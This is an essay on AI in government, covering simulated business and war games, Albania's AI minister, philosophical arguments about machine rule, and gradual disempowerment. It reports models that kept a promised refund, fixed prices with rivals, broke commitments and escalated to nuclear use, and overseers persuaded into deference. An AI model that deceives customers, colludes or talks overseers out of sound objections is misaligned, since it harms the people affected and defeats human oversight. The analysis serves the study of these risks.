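In simulations, newer models make good profits. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs an imaginary vending machine business for a year, dealing with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. The score is the money it has at the end. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives the results of three models from early 2026: $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6.

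The winner traded dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". When several models competed in the same market, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a later contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished first in that contest with an average of $11,182.

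Much of this behaviour can be explained by the models' instructions, which were to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. The models may also have identified the customers as imaginary. Still, the opposite happened in the office shop, where the model was too accommodating to make money. More capable models seem to have kept better books and planned further ahead, but they could also exploit an objective that counted only money. The hacking agents of July 2026 similarly pursued a score by means their developers had not intended.

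A mayor who used the most profitable of these models to run the city's car parks would need to give it much more instruction than "earn money". She would also need a way to detect when it had agreed prices with the private car park across the road.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join his cabinet. He said it would oversee all public procurement and make tenders completely free of corruption, since nobody could bribe or threaten it. Tirana Times (2025) reports that Article 3 of the presidential decree appointing Rama made him directly responsible for Diella. The decree did not give Diella any power to award contracts.

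The opposition leader Sali Berisha, who has faced corruption accusations himself, called the appointment unconstitutional. "Who will control Diella?" he asked, according to Channels TV. Under the decree, Rama will, but he also leads the government whose contracts Diella was supposed to keep free of corruption. A losing bidder could still suspect favouritism because, although the software has no relatives to favour, the people who chose its data and instructions might.

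In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for the director of the state agency that had developed Diella, Albania's AI minister, while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging at the agency. The allegations were unproven and did not concern Diella's own decisions. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha sued the government in February 2026, saying that it had used her face and voice for the character without permission. There appears to be no public record of Diella awarding a contract.

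Diella therefore provides little evidence about whether a machine can judge bids well. The problem is its accountability, and making Diella more intelligent would not fix that. The government could reduce the problem by publishing how the system scores each bid, having an outside body test the system, and letting losing bidders appeal to a person. These measures would also help if officials scored the bids.

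### Language models in simulated crises

No government is known to have let a language model decide whether to go to war, so the evidence comes from games. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put AI models in charge of eight imaginary countries. On each of 14 turns, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models they tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, even in games that began without a conflict. Nuclear strikes were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been through safety training.

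In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a newer experiment with stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

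Weak capability doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because the models predicted their opponents' moves, built reputations for keeping their word and then broke it when the stakes were high. Their objective rewarded winning, and they weren't told of any voters or generals they would have to answer to. Nobody died in the games either, which may be why human players of war games also sometimes use nuclear weapons, though real leaders have not used them since 1945. When Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models, the two groups broadly agreed but differed on particular actions.

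Twenty-one games in scenarios designed by one researcher can help show how to test a model, but they can't show what it would do with real missiles. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, and lost them. When it had a deadline, it escalated sharply as time ran out and won most of its games. A defence ministry that tested it only without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious.

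## Could a machine have the right to rule?

Suppose a machine has none of the faults that ruined Robodebt or emptied the café in Stockholm. It has advised a government on health care for twenty years, its plans have nearly always worked better than the ministers' own, and engineers have good evidence that it is safe. Parliament now lets it decide. The machine closes a small town's hospital and spends the money on ambulances and a larger hospital 40 kilometres away, which will save about 30 lives a year. Most people in the town wanted to keep their hospital, but they must still pay taxes for the new arrangement, and the police will remove anyone who occupies the old building. The machine may be correct about the 30 lives, but the townspeople can still ask what gives it the right to decide for them.

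### From good results to authority

Advocates of machine rule could answer that governments exist to get good results, so the right to govern belongs to whoever gets the best ones. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), sets out an old argument of this kind for rule by a human elite. With a machine in the elite's place, it runs as follows:

1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
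2. The machine knows the better answers more often than people do.
3. Whoever knows the answers should rule.
4. So the machine should rule.

Some defenders of democracy deny the first premise and treat political questions as matters of taste, but few of them would say that about whether slavery is wrong. Others deny that a small elite knows more than everyone else, but that objection doesn't apply to a machine that has already proved to be a better judge than people.

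The philosopher David Estlund rejects the third premise in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009). He uses the term *expert/boss fallacy* for the inference that people have authority because they know what should be done. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of his debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than her patient what would cure him, but her right to operate comes mainly from his consent.

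Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund proposes that everyone with a reasonable, or "qualified", point of view must be able to accept the justification for that authority. The view that one's own race should rule doesn't qualify, nor do the views of the crazy or the vicious. But a mistaken view can qualify. Even if one religion were true and its priests knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so the priests' knowledge would not entitle them to force atheists to obey.

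Estlund still thinks results matter. If parliament flipped a coin to choose between two hospital plans, the choice would be perfectly fair, but people would have little reason to obey it. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must hold a prisoner whom a jury has convicted, even if the verdict was wrong, partly because trials tend to convict the right people. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people because democracy does better than chance and every qualified point of view can accept it. He allows that more accurate procedures may exist.

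In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" seems a far better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's standard came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The worry is fair, because much depends on who counts as qualified. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund conceded that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate.

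A machine's long public record might also weaken Estlund's objection, which relies on reasonable doubt about who the experts are. After twenty years of published forecasts, it might be unreasonable to doubt that the machine predicts deaths better than ministers do. Estlund holds that if people would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, it can bind them as if they had consented. His theory might therefore allow the machine to decide how many ambulances a region needs. It is much less likely to allow the machine to decide whether 30 lives a year are worth more than letting old people die near their families, because reasonable people could doubt that the machine is an expert on that.

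The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy without claiming that experts deserve power. In his reply to Estlund, quoted in part in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. This is a serious objection to giving ignorant voters power, but it doesn't show that a machine should have that power instead.

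Somebody must also choose the values a governing machine acts on. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that certainty about the right values would justify imposing them. Since reasonable people disagree, even about whether there are right answers, some philosophers want everyone affected to have a say instead. A machine's claim to have found the right values would not remove the need for that say unless people had good reason to believe the claim.

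### Guardians without human failings

In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued against what he called *guardianship*, rule by a specially qualified few, which Plato had recommended. He thought guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and that no group had ever shown the necessary competence. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligence might have the necessary knowledge even though no human could. Dahl's critique would then have to rest on something other than human failings.

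Robert Dahl thought that governing requires judgments about which good things to give up and which risks to run, and that no science supplies these. He also described democracy as a gamble that "a people, in acting autonomously, will learn how to act rightly". A perfect ruler would make the gamble unnecessary, but it would also take away the chance to learn. People would also have to choose the ruler and decide whether it was still fit to rule, although they would know much less than it did. A machine's lack of greed or ambition would make it a better ruler, but people would find it no easier to judge whether it was fit to rule.

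### An adviser with a perfect record

A governing machine probably has its best chance of legitimacy under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority. On this view, an authority is legitimate over people if obeying it helps them act on the reasons they already have more successfully than deciding for themselves would. They don't have to understand its orders. A pilot, for example, has reason to avoid other planes, and she does this better by obeying an air traffic controller than by relying on what she can see through the window.

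Suppose citizens already have reason to prevent deaths, and a machine's last 60 health plans all prevented more deaths than the ministers' plans would have. That is a strong argument for giving up the power to reject the machine's next plan, but even a perfect record leaves room for error. A machine that failed 5% of the time would still have almost a 5% chance of getting 60 decisions right in a row, and few countries reorganise their hospitals often enough to test it more than 60 times within a lifetime. The record also depends on estimates of what would have happened under the ministers' plans, which were never carried out.

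Rost adds that people can use a track record only if they can assess it independently. A superintelligence could influence the measures by which people judged it, and it might eventually be the only one able to tell whether those measures still captured what people cared about. For example, ministers could count deaths but might miss a slow decline in how kindly nurses treated the dying.

Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying experts helps only if following them reliably is easier than working out the right decision oneself. He thinks citizens of a divided society either have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over everyone. A single machine with a long public record might avoid this problem. But if three companies' machines recommended different health budgets, citizens would again have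 to decide which to trust.

Raz also recognised that some decisions are more important to make for oneself than to make well. A matchmaking program with a perfect record would have no authority over whom anyone married. Few people care more about choosing interest rates themselves than about getting them right, but many would feel that way about their country's constitution. A machine's perfect record is therefore a strong argument for obeying it only where people care mainly about the result and can check it.

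### Decisions nobody can follow

*Public reason* is the requirement that political power be justified by reasons citizens can understand and assess. In the version associated with the philosopher John Rawls, all reasonable citizens must be able to accept those reasons. The machine's hospital plan could be the right one and still fail this requirement if its reasoning takes 40 million steps and uses concepts that no human has.

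Rost distinguishes *opaque* reasoning, which people lack the tools or permission to examine, from *incomprehensible* reasoning, which they couldn't follow even with full access. Better tools or a court order might fix opacity. A determined reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because she thinks in roughly the way the judge does. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because making it reason as people do would remove the advantage that justified consulting it.

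That may be too pessimistic, because an answer that is hard to find can still be easy to check. Shadow prices can show that an economic plan is within 1% of the best possible, without anyone retracing the computer's search. The machine could similarly publish how many lives it expected the hospital closure to save, how much weight it gave to longer journeys, and who would be worse off. People could argue about the weights immediately and check the forecasts later.

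This reply fails if the machine's supposed advantage lies in the weights themselves. If the machine justifies the closure by a moral principle no human can understand, the town cannot assess that justification. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns of a slide into blind deference, because nobody would seem qualified to resist a judgment that people regarded as superintelligent. It recommends using AI summaries of public opinion to help citizens understand themselves, but advises against making the summaries binding.

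People accept some things that nobody fully understands, such as general anaesthetics. But a patient can see that other people wake up safely, and she can refuse the drug. The townspeople have a stronger claim to an explanation because they have to pay for the machine's plan whether or not they agree.

### A ruler who never interferes

Suppose the machine has final authority but never uses it. For fifty years it has blocked none of parliament's laws. Nobody could remove the machine or stop it from taking over tomorrow, but it has given no sign that it will. Most people would say the citizens are free, since nothing has prevented them from doing what they want.

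The philosopher Philip Pettit would disagree, because he defines freedom as the absence of *domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary if the person affected doesn't control it, even if it is wise and kind. In Pettit's view, a horse isn't free just because its rider lets it go where it likes.

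In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow used this idea to argue that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master, and that we would live like well-treated pets. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes his remark that a benevolent dictator "is still a dictator". Sparrow thinks the final check on any government is that its citizens could overthrow it, and he doubts they could do this to a superintelligence.

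Luck replies that the same reasoning would give people a reason to hope that God doesn't exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. He also imagines a future in which people, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A machine that could never act against human interests would have to allow the attack, but one that could overrule people would stop it. Luck thinks the second outcome is clearly better. He concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something good is able to stop them from doing wrong. He compares this ability to stop people to the power parents have over their children.

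Luck shows that preventing domination isn't always the most important thing, but his examples give less support to a machine that governs. Believers don't think they appointed God, whereas a country that installed such a machine would be choosing a master it could have done without. The alien attack gives a reason to stop people from harming others, which a court with narrow powers could do, but it gives no reason to run their hospitals. Parents' authority also ends when their children grow up, while the machine's might never end. Luck admits that the comparison with children is imperfect, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

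A better objection to Pettit, which the philosopher Thomas Simpson made in a broader form in 2017, is that his standard seems impossible to meet. The army could probably seize power in most countries, so its generals would seem to dominate everybody already. But generals need thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and those soldiers can refuse, whereas a superintelligence that ran the weapons and the power stations might need nobody's help. So how far a machine dominates people depends on how much it still needs them and on whether the law lets them dismiss it.

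### Officials who cannot question the output

The problem can arise long before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" more broadly than Lechterman does, for any system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He separates the worry that such systems secretly collect personal data from the worry that nobody can understand their decisions. The second worry would remain even if everyone had agreed to share their data.

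Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. A court that tortured witnesses would be illegitimate even if torture made its verdicts more accurate, and so would a court that treated everyone with respect but kept convicting the innocent. An accurate algorithm can therefore weaken a government's legitimacy if it prevents people from understanding or taking part in decisions.

Imagine a tax office whose software finds twice as much fraud as human inspectors and flags fewer honest people. It flags a shopkeeper because of a pattern that nobody can describe. An inspector can overrule it, but she doesn't know why it flagged him. Switching the software off would protect her role but lead to more false accusations. Danaher argues that resisting such systems would be morally undesirable and that making room for human understanding within them would be difficult. He doubts that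 either approach would work without sacrificing other things people value.

He may be too pessimistic about the tax office. It could let the software choose whom to investigate, but require inspectors to prove any debt from records that the shopkeeper can see and dispute. It is much easier to justify investigating someone without an explanation than penalizing them without one.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after the judge considered his score from COMPAS, the program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not examine how the program had calculated his score. The court upheld his sentence but ruled that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it, and that judges must receive written warnings about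 the program's limitations.

Rost regards the warnings as an admission that the arrangement was not fully legitimate. He also cites research that found the program performed no better than untrained volunteers who had only a little information about each defendant. This weakness made the court's distinction easier to apply, because a judge could sensibly trust her own view over the score. If a program were right far more often than she was, she would have little reason to depart from its advice and no reliable way to tell when she should. The program might then be making the decision in practice, even though the ruling would still leave it to her.

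### A people's moral record

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, first argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI that makes better decisions than any person or group. Two familiar objections show how this could be so. The *demographic objection* is that giving educated people more votes would favour the social groups they mostly come from. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* treats this objection as weak even against human experts. Another objection is that extra votes for some citizens insult the others. But a machine has no social class, and if it makes all the decisions, citizens have no power, so no citizen has more power than another.

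Donahue nevertheless thinks that every form of epistocracy has a fundamental flaw, which he calls the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. It is valuable for a people, and not only for the individuals in it, to have an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.
2. A people achieves something only if it plays a real part in deciding to do it.
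3. Under epistocracy, whoever is most likely to be right decides instead.
4. So even an epistocracy that always decided correctly would deprive the people of something valuable.

In 1893, New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections, after nearly 32,000 women had signed a petition. If a machine had calculated that women deserved the vote and granted it, they would have had the same right. People could still have been kind or heroic, but New Zealanders could not have counted women's suffrage among the things they had done together. Even a flawless ruler might deprive people of such shared achievements, and objections based on bias or incompetence cannot explain that loss.

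Suppose a machine could prevent 10,000 child deaths a year if it governed, but a country keeps its elected government so that its people can go on achieving things together. The children's parents could reply that their children did not exist to help other people develop morally. Letting 10,000 children die each year would also be a terrible moral failure by the country, which would undermine the collective achievement it was trying to protect. Collective moral achievement therefore can't plausibly outweigh losses that large.

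A country could reasonably accept slightly slower growth, or slightly less efficient trains, so that its people keep making their own decisions. Donahue's standard also requires only an *adequate* opportunity to do so. A people could let a machine buy all its medicines and still decide for itself whether to take in refugees or ban factory farming. His objection is most convincing against handing every decision to a machine permanently. The generation that voted for the handover might count it as an achievement, but their grandchildren would have had no part in it.

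### What makes central banks acceptable

Democracies already let unelected experts make binding decisions. Since June 1997 a committee of the Bank of England has set British interest rates, while the government sets the inflation target, currently 2%. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write a public letter explaining why. Members of parliament question the committee, new members regularly replace old ones, and parliament can change the law. The committee's right to set rates depends on these checks as well as on its skill.

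Rost uses central banks to explain how accountability normally works. People can see what an institution is doing, demand an explanation, and impose consequences if they are not satisfied. One of these checks can make up for a weakness in another. A committee of legislators might still be able to demand answers from a secretive central bank and replace its governor.

He argues that these checks would fail together if people tried to supervise a superintelligence, because each depends on their ability to evaluate it. Suppose each of three checks misses one serious mistake in five. All three would miss the same mistake less than 1% of the time if they failed independently, but 20% of the time if relying on the same ability made them fail on the same mistakes. A fourth check of the same kind would not reduce that 20%.

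In an April 2026 preprint, Rost considers six conditions that a governing machine would have to meet. He calls a failure *structural* if it would arise no matter how the machine was built.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's verdict on a superintelligent ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
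| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest its decisions | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels of government can't handle | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | It has to explain itself and can face consequences | Depends mainly on technical progress |
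| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |

Independent courts could enforce limits on the machine's powers, and several machines could check one another so that a single breakdown wouldn't stop the government. Rost doesn't think such measures would solve the first two problems. Theories of public reason and non-domination assume that rulers and citizens have roughly comparable minds, so it is unclear what they would require of a superintelligence.

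Rost applies these tests to a fairly cautious proposal. A constitution would restrict a superintelligence to one area within a system with several levels of government, such as checking whether countries were keeping a treaty. National and local governments would keep all other powers. Human institutions could suspend, replace or abolish the machine, and its authority would lapse unless they regularly renewed it. Rost doesn't claim that this is feasible or desirable. He assumes that the machine at least tries to do its job, and still finds that its superior ability would put pressure on every limit. For example, each success would give legislatures a reason to hand over another power.

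Rost considers the objection that his conclusion is circular because he took the conditions from theories designed for human government and applied them to machines. He answers that the same conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, while the sentencing program does badly on legitimacy. This shows that the framework doesn't condemn everything, but it doesn't give people who care only about results a reason to accept all six conditions. Rost also admits that real institutions don't fully meet the conditions either, so calling each one necessary seems too strict.

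Whether a machine could have the right to rule also depends on how hard it is to understand in a particular job. If parliament let a machine set interest rates within a narrow range, everyone could still see the inflation rate, and parliament could appoint another machine or restore the committee. A machine's explanations could not easily replace a governor's testimony, but most of the checks on the Bank of England would survive. The comparison with central banks supports this kind of limited delegation much better than it supports giving a machine final authority over a whole government.

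### Building a machine to govern

Even limited delegation raises the question of who holds the power. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), measures power over people by how strongly it affects them, how much of their lives it covers, and how many people are subject to it. Final authority over a country's economy and laws would be extreme by all three measures. Lazar thinks a system itself very probably has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could act differently, and is not under anyone else's effective control. A program that only carries out its owner's rules doesn't meet these conditions, so the power belongs to the owner.

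If the makers of a governing machine effectively control it, they are the real rulers, and citizens can ask who appointed them. If nobody controls it, citizens cannot hold anyone responsible for how it uses its power. In Lazar's view, power is justified only if the right people hold it and use it for good purposes, through proper procedures.

In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, though they think the models could improve informal public debate. Some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves, so a government that automates them loses something even if the result is the same. A model might predict perfectly how every resident of the hospital town would vote, but the residents would not have voted, and those on the losing side would have had no chance to change their neighbours'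 minds.

Lazar's case is weaker if an elected parliament authorises a machine to do a narrow job and can, in practice, take the job back. It also allows a parliament to use the machine's advice. Members could ask it for a hospital plan every year, publish its forecasts and then vote. They would sometimes reject a plan that would have saved lives, and would then have to explain their vote to the patients' families.

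## How control could pass to machines without a decision to hand it over

If a machine drafts a hospital plan every year and parliament votes on it, parliament legally has the final say. But its members may stop rejecting plans after they have had to defend a few rejections to patients' families. Control would then have passed to the machine, even though parliament kept all its powers and nobody proposed that the machine should rule. Companies, tax offices and armies could lose control of their decisions in a similar way.

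### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

An influential account of how this could happen to a whole society comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work.
2. Competition rewards companies and governments that replace people with faster and cheaper AI.
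3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
4. Votes and purchases then have less effect, and people who lose influence over the economy find it harder to defend their influence over the government.
5. So people could permanently lose control of their society even if no AI ever tried to take it.

In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70% of that output. Most people can buy coffee because they earn wages, and cafés sell it because those people want it. If AI did the work, those wages would disappear. Unless governments redistributed income on a huge scale, businesses would have less reason to supply what people want.

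Governments would also have less reason to listen to their citizens. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's wages and purchases, a general strike that halved this income would cost it 40% of its revenue, so it would probably negotiate. If 80% came from AI companies and only 20% from people, the same strike would cost it 10%. Governments also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with autonomous weapons would not need troops who were willing to fire, though it might lose control of the weapons.

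Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), which recommends taxing the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process, makes the same comparison. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. A more serious problem for the comparison is Norway, which earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Needing citizens' taxes is therefore only one of a government's reasons to listen to them.

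People might keep the vote while their representatives come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues call people's loss of influence *relative* disempowerment if they stay prosperous, and *absolute* disempowerment if they struggle to meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### Why a firm might drop its reviewers

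The second step of the argument requires competition strong enough to make people give up control they would rather keep. Suppose several freight firms use the same AI to quote prices. Each firm handles 1,000 jobs a month and earns $200 per job before the cost of mistakes. The AI gets 2% of quotes wrong, and each wrong quote costs the firm $2,000. Reviewers who cost $20,000 a month catch three-quarters of the mistakes but delay every quote by a day. A firm gains 150 jobs a month if it quotes a day before its rivals and loses 150 if it quotes a day after them.

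| Firm's monthly profit | Rivals keep their reviewers | Rivals drop their reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its reviewers | $170,000 | $141,500 |
| Firm drops its reviewers | $184,000 | $160,000 |

Each firm earns more by dropping its reviewers, whatever its rivals do. But once they have all dropped them, each earns $10,000 a month less than when they all had reviewers, and there are four times as many wrong quotes. The AI now sets prices for the whole industry, though no manager wanted this.

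The outcome depends on who pays for the mistakes. If courts made firms compensate customers, so that each wrong quote cost $4,000, it would be profitable to keep the reviewers, whatever rivals did. A law that required only a human signature would achieve much less, because one clerk could spend ten seconds on each of the 1,000 quotes and approve them all in less than three hours a month.

People who keep their jobs may still have little influence over the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well, important work could gradually move away from what people want while people are still doing it.

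The change could also be sudden. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms may gradually reduce their share of human workers. But if an industry is already split between all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can make machine production cheaper and drive the all-human firms out of business at once.

### Approval that no longer checks anything

The freight clerk's approval is a formality because she has no time to review what she approves. Approval can also become a formality when people have as much time as they want. In *AI 2027*, the members of the Oversight Committee stop objecting because the superintelligences have persuaded them every time they objected before.

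In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo compares a decision handoff to a child king trusting his grand vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. The comparison suggests that if outsiders can predict a committee's decisions from the machine's views alone, the machine is probably making those decisions.

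The committee may have been right to give way every time. But a machine good enough to correct the members' mistakes could probably also talk them out of a sound objection, and they might not be able to tell the difference. They could test themselves by having an independent team slip flawed proposals in among the real ones, much as airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to luggage scans. The number of planted flaws they caught, whether 18 out of 20 or only one, would show whether they were providing a real check. The test would become harder to run as the machine's plans became harder to understand, because the team would have to understand a plan well enough to plant a flaw in it.

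### From economic control to political control

A machine that only ran the economy could still affect politics. Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government in full control of the economy would control the means people need for all their other aims. Newspapers, for example, need paper, and from 1935 the Mexican government controlled the supply of newsprint through a state company. It could therefore punish a critical newspaper by withholding paper, without censoring it. A planning machine could do similar damage by accident if it allocated paper according to past sales, because a new opposition newspaper would get none.

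Redistribution can create the same kind of dependence. If AI took most jobs and the government supported everyone out of taxes on AI companies, people would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people would solve an economic problem by relying even more on the state. The token tax has this drawback, although people without wages would still need the money.

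Political freedom can survive central planning. Britain's wartime government directed workers and raw materials, yet voters removed Winston Churchill from office in July 1945. But that government needed millions of voters in its factories and armed forces. A government with machines to do those jobs might find it easier to ignore an election result.

Courts and laws are supposed to stop control from passing to machines without a decision, but AI agents may come to help make and enforce the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to be *subjects* of law in practice, since their actions can comply with it or break it, *consumers* of law that sign contracts and perhaps go to court, and *producers and enforcers* of law. AI agents can already draft statutes, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges, though critics dispute whether they should.

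These roles can overlap. One copy of an AI might draft a 900-page law on auditing AI systems, while another summarises it for the minister and a third advises the court on its meaning. Parliament would still pass the law and a judge would still sign the ruling, but a mistake shared by all three copies, like those shared by Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI boss, might go unnoticed. Developers who train an AI to obey the law would also have to consider that AIs had helped to write it. Kolt thinks humans and AI agents may eventually reshape the legal order together, and he hopes the result will preserve or even strengthen human agency.

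Automated enforcement could remove another safeguard. Police and other officials now soften some bad laws by using their judgment or refusing to apply them. A machine that enforced every rule immediately would make the law more consistent, but people would lose that protection.

### Who would lose control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that some would still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. Governments could tax anything that AIs earned for themselves. The post also questions why presidents and chief executives would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers could warn them. Its rough guess is that everyone losing control despite technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

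This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people who own no shares. Even owners' wealth may not give them lasting power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

The reply also assumes that AIs would own little or nothing. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that the law should not make AI systems legal persons now. One of his reasons is that a self-driving car with no assets could not pay for the damage it caused, so its maker could avoid liability by blaming the car. Governments could fix this by letting AIs own property, but then human owners would no longer be sure of receiving all the income from capital.

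*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expresses doubt that handing control to a well-aligned AI would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Bentham's Bulldog takes the same position, and both face the difficulty of showing that the AI has the right values. The post adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help, but this requires that they keep the means to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a country could delegate a great deal without permanently disempowering its people, as long as they could realistically take back control.

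Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. People act on what they expect to happen, so a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. Fear of AI might likewise cause strikes or serious conflict long before any machine could govern. He calls such a break in society a *social singularity*.

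Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to watch this passively. Polls in 2026 found widespread opposition, and protesters held a March Against AI Extinction in London that November. But few American voters ranked AI among their most important issues. To make a difference, opposition also has to change what companies and governments gain by delegating. The freight firms' managers, for example, could all have opposed dropping their reviewers and still dropped them.

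Kulveit and colleagues may also overestimate how well institutions serve people today. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that their framework depends on institutions serving people well enough now that people can correct them. If today's institutions serve people badly, people have less to lose but also start with weaker means of stopping the process.

### What the proposed limits protect

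The main proposals for limiting the loss of control protect different things.

| Proposal | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI that informs and represents citizens | People's ability to understand decisions and influence them | Years of development, and dependence on whoever owns the AI |
| Human institutions that stay in working order | The ability to take decisions back | Staff and practice that look wasteful while the machine does well |
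| Slower AI development | Time to test systems and agree on rules | Delayed benefits, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
| A ban on superintelligence | The option of never handing over control | Whatever only a superintelligence could achieve, and intrusive inspections |

The political economist Andrew Hall, who helped measure the political slant of AI models, favours the first. By "political superintelligence" he means tools that help citizens and their representatives understand problems and contest power, not a machine that makes political decisions for them. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, he suggests everyone could have an AI delegate to watch the city council, claim benefits and recommend how to vote.

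Hall's own experiments show how far off this is. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read the party's website but few established newspapers. Agents advising on shareholder votes changed their recommendations when he reworded the proposals slightly. Agents given repetitive work were more likely to express grievances in Marxist terms. When he asked a group of agents to govern themselves, they expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and did almost nothing else.

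Hall thinks researchers can solve these problems by testing agents where little is at stake. Companies' ownership of the agents may be a harder problem, because a citizen who asked her delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it would have no guarantee that it would comply. Hall wants companies to accept something like a trustee's duty to the user, with technical safeguards that would expose violations.

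Even a loyal delegate could leave its owner with little control. If most voters followed their delegates' recommendations without reading them, they would be approving decisions much as the Oversight Committee does. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* tries to avoid this by keeping AI summaries of public opinion non-binding. That helps only if politicians are willing to depart from a summary that everyone believes is accurate.

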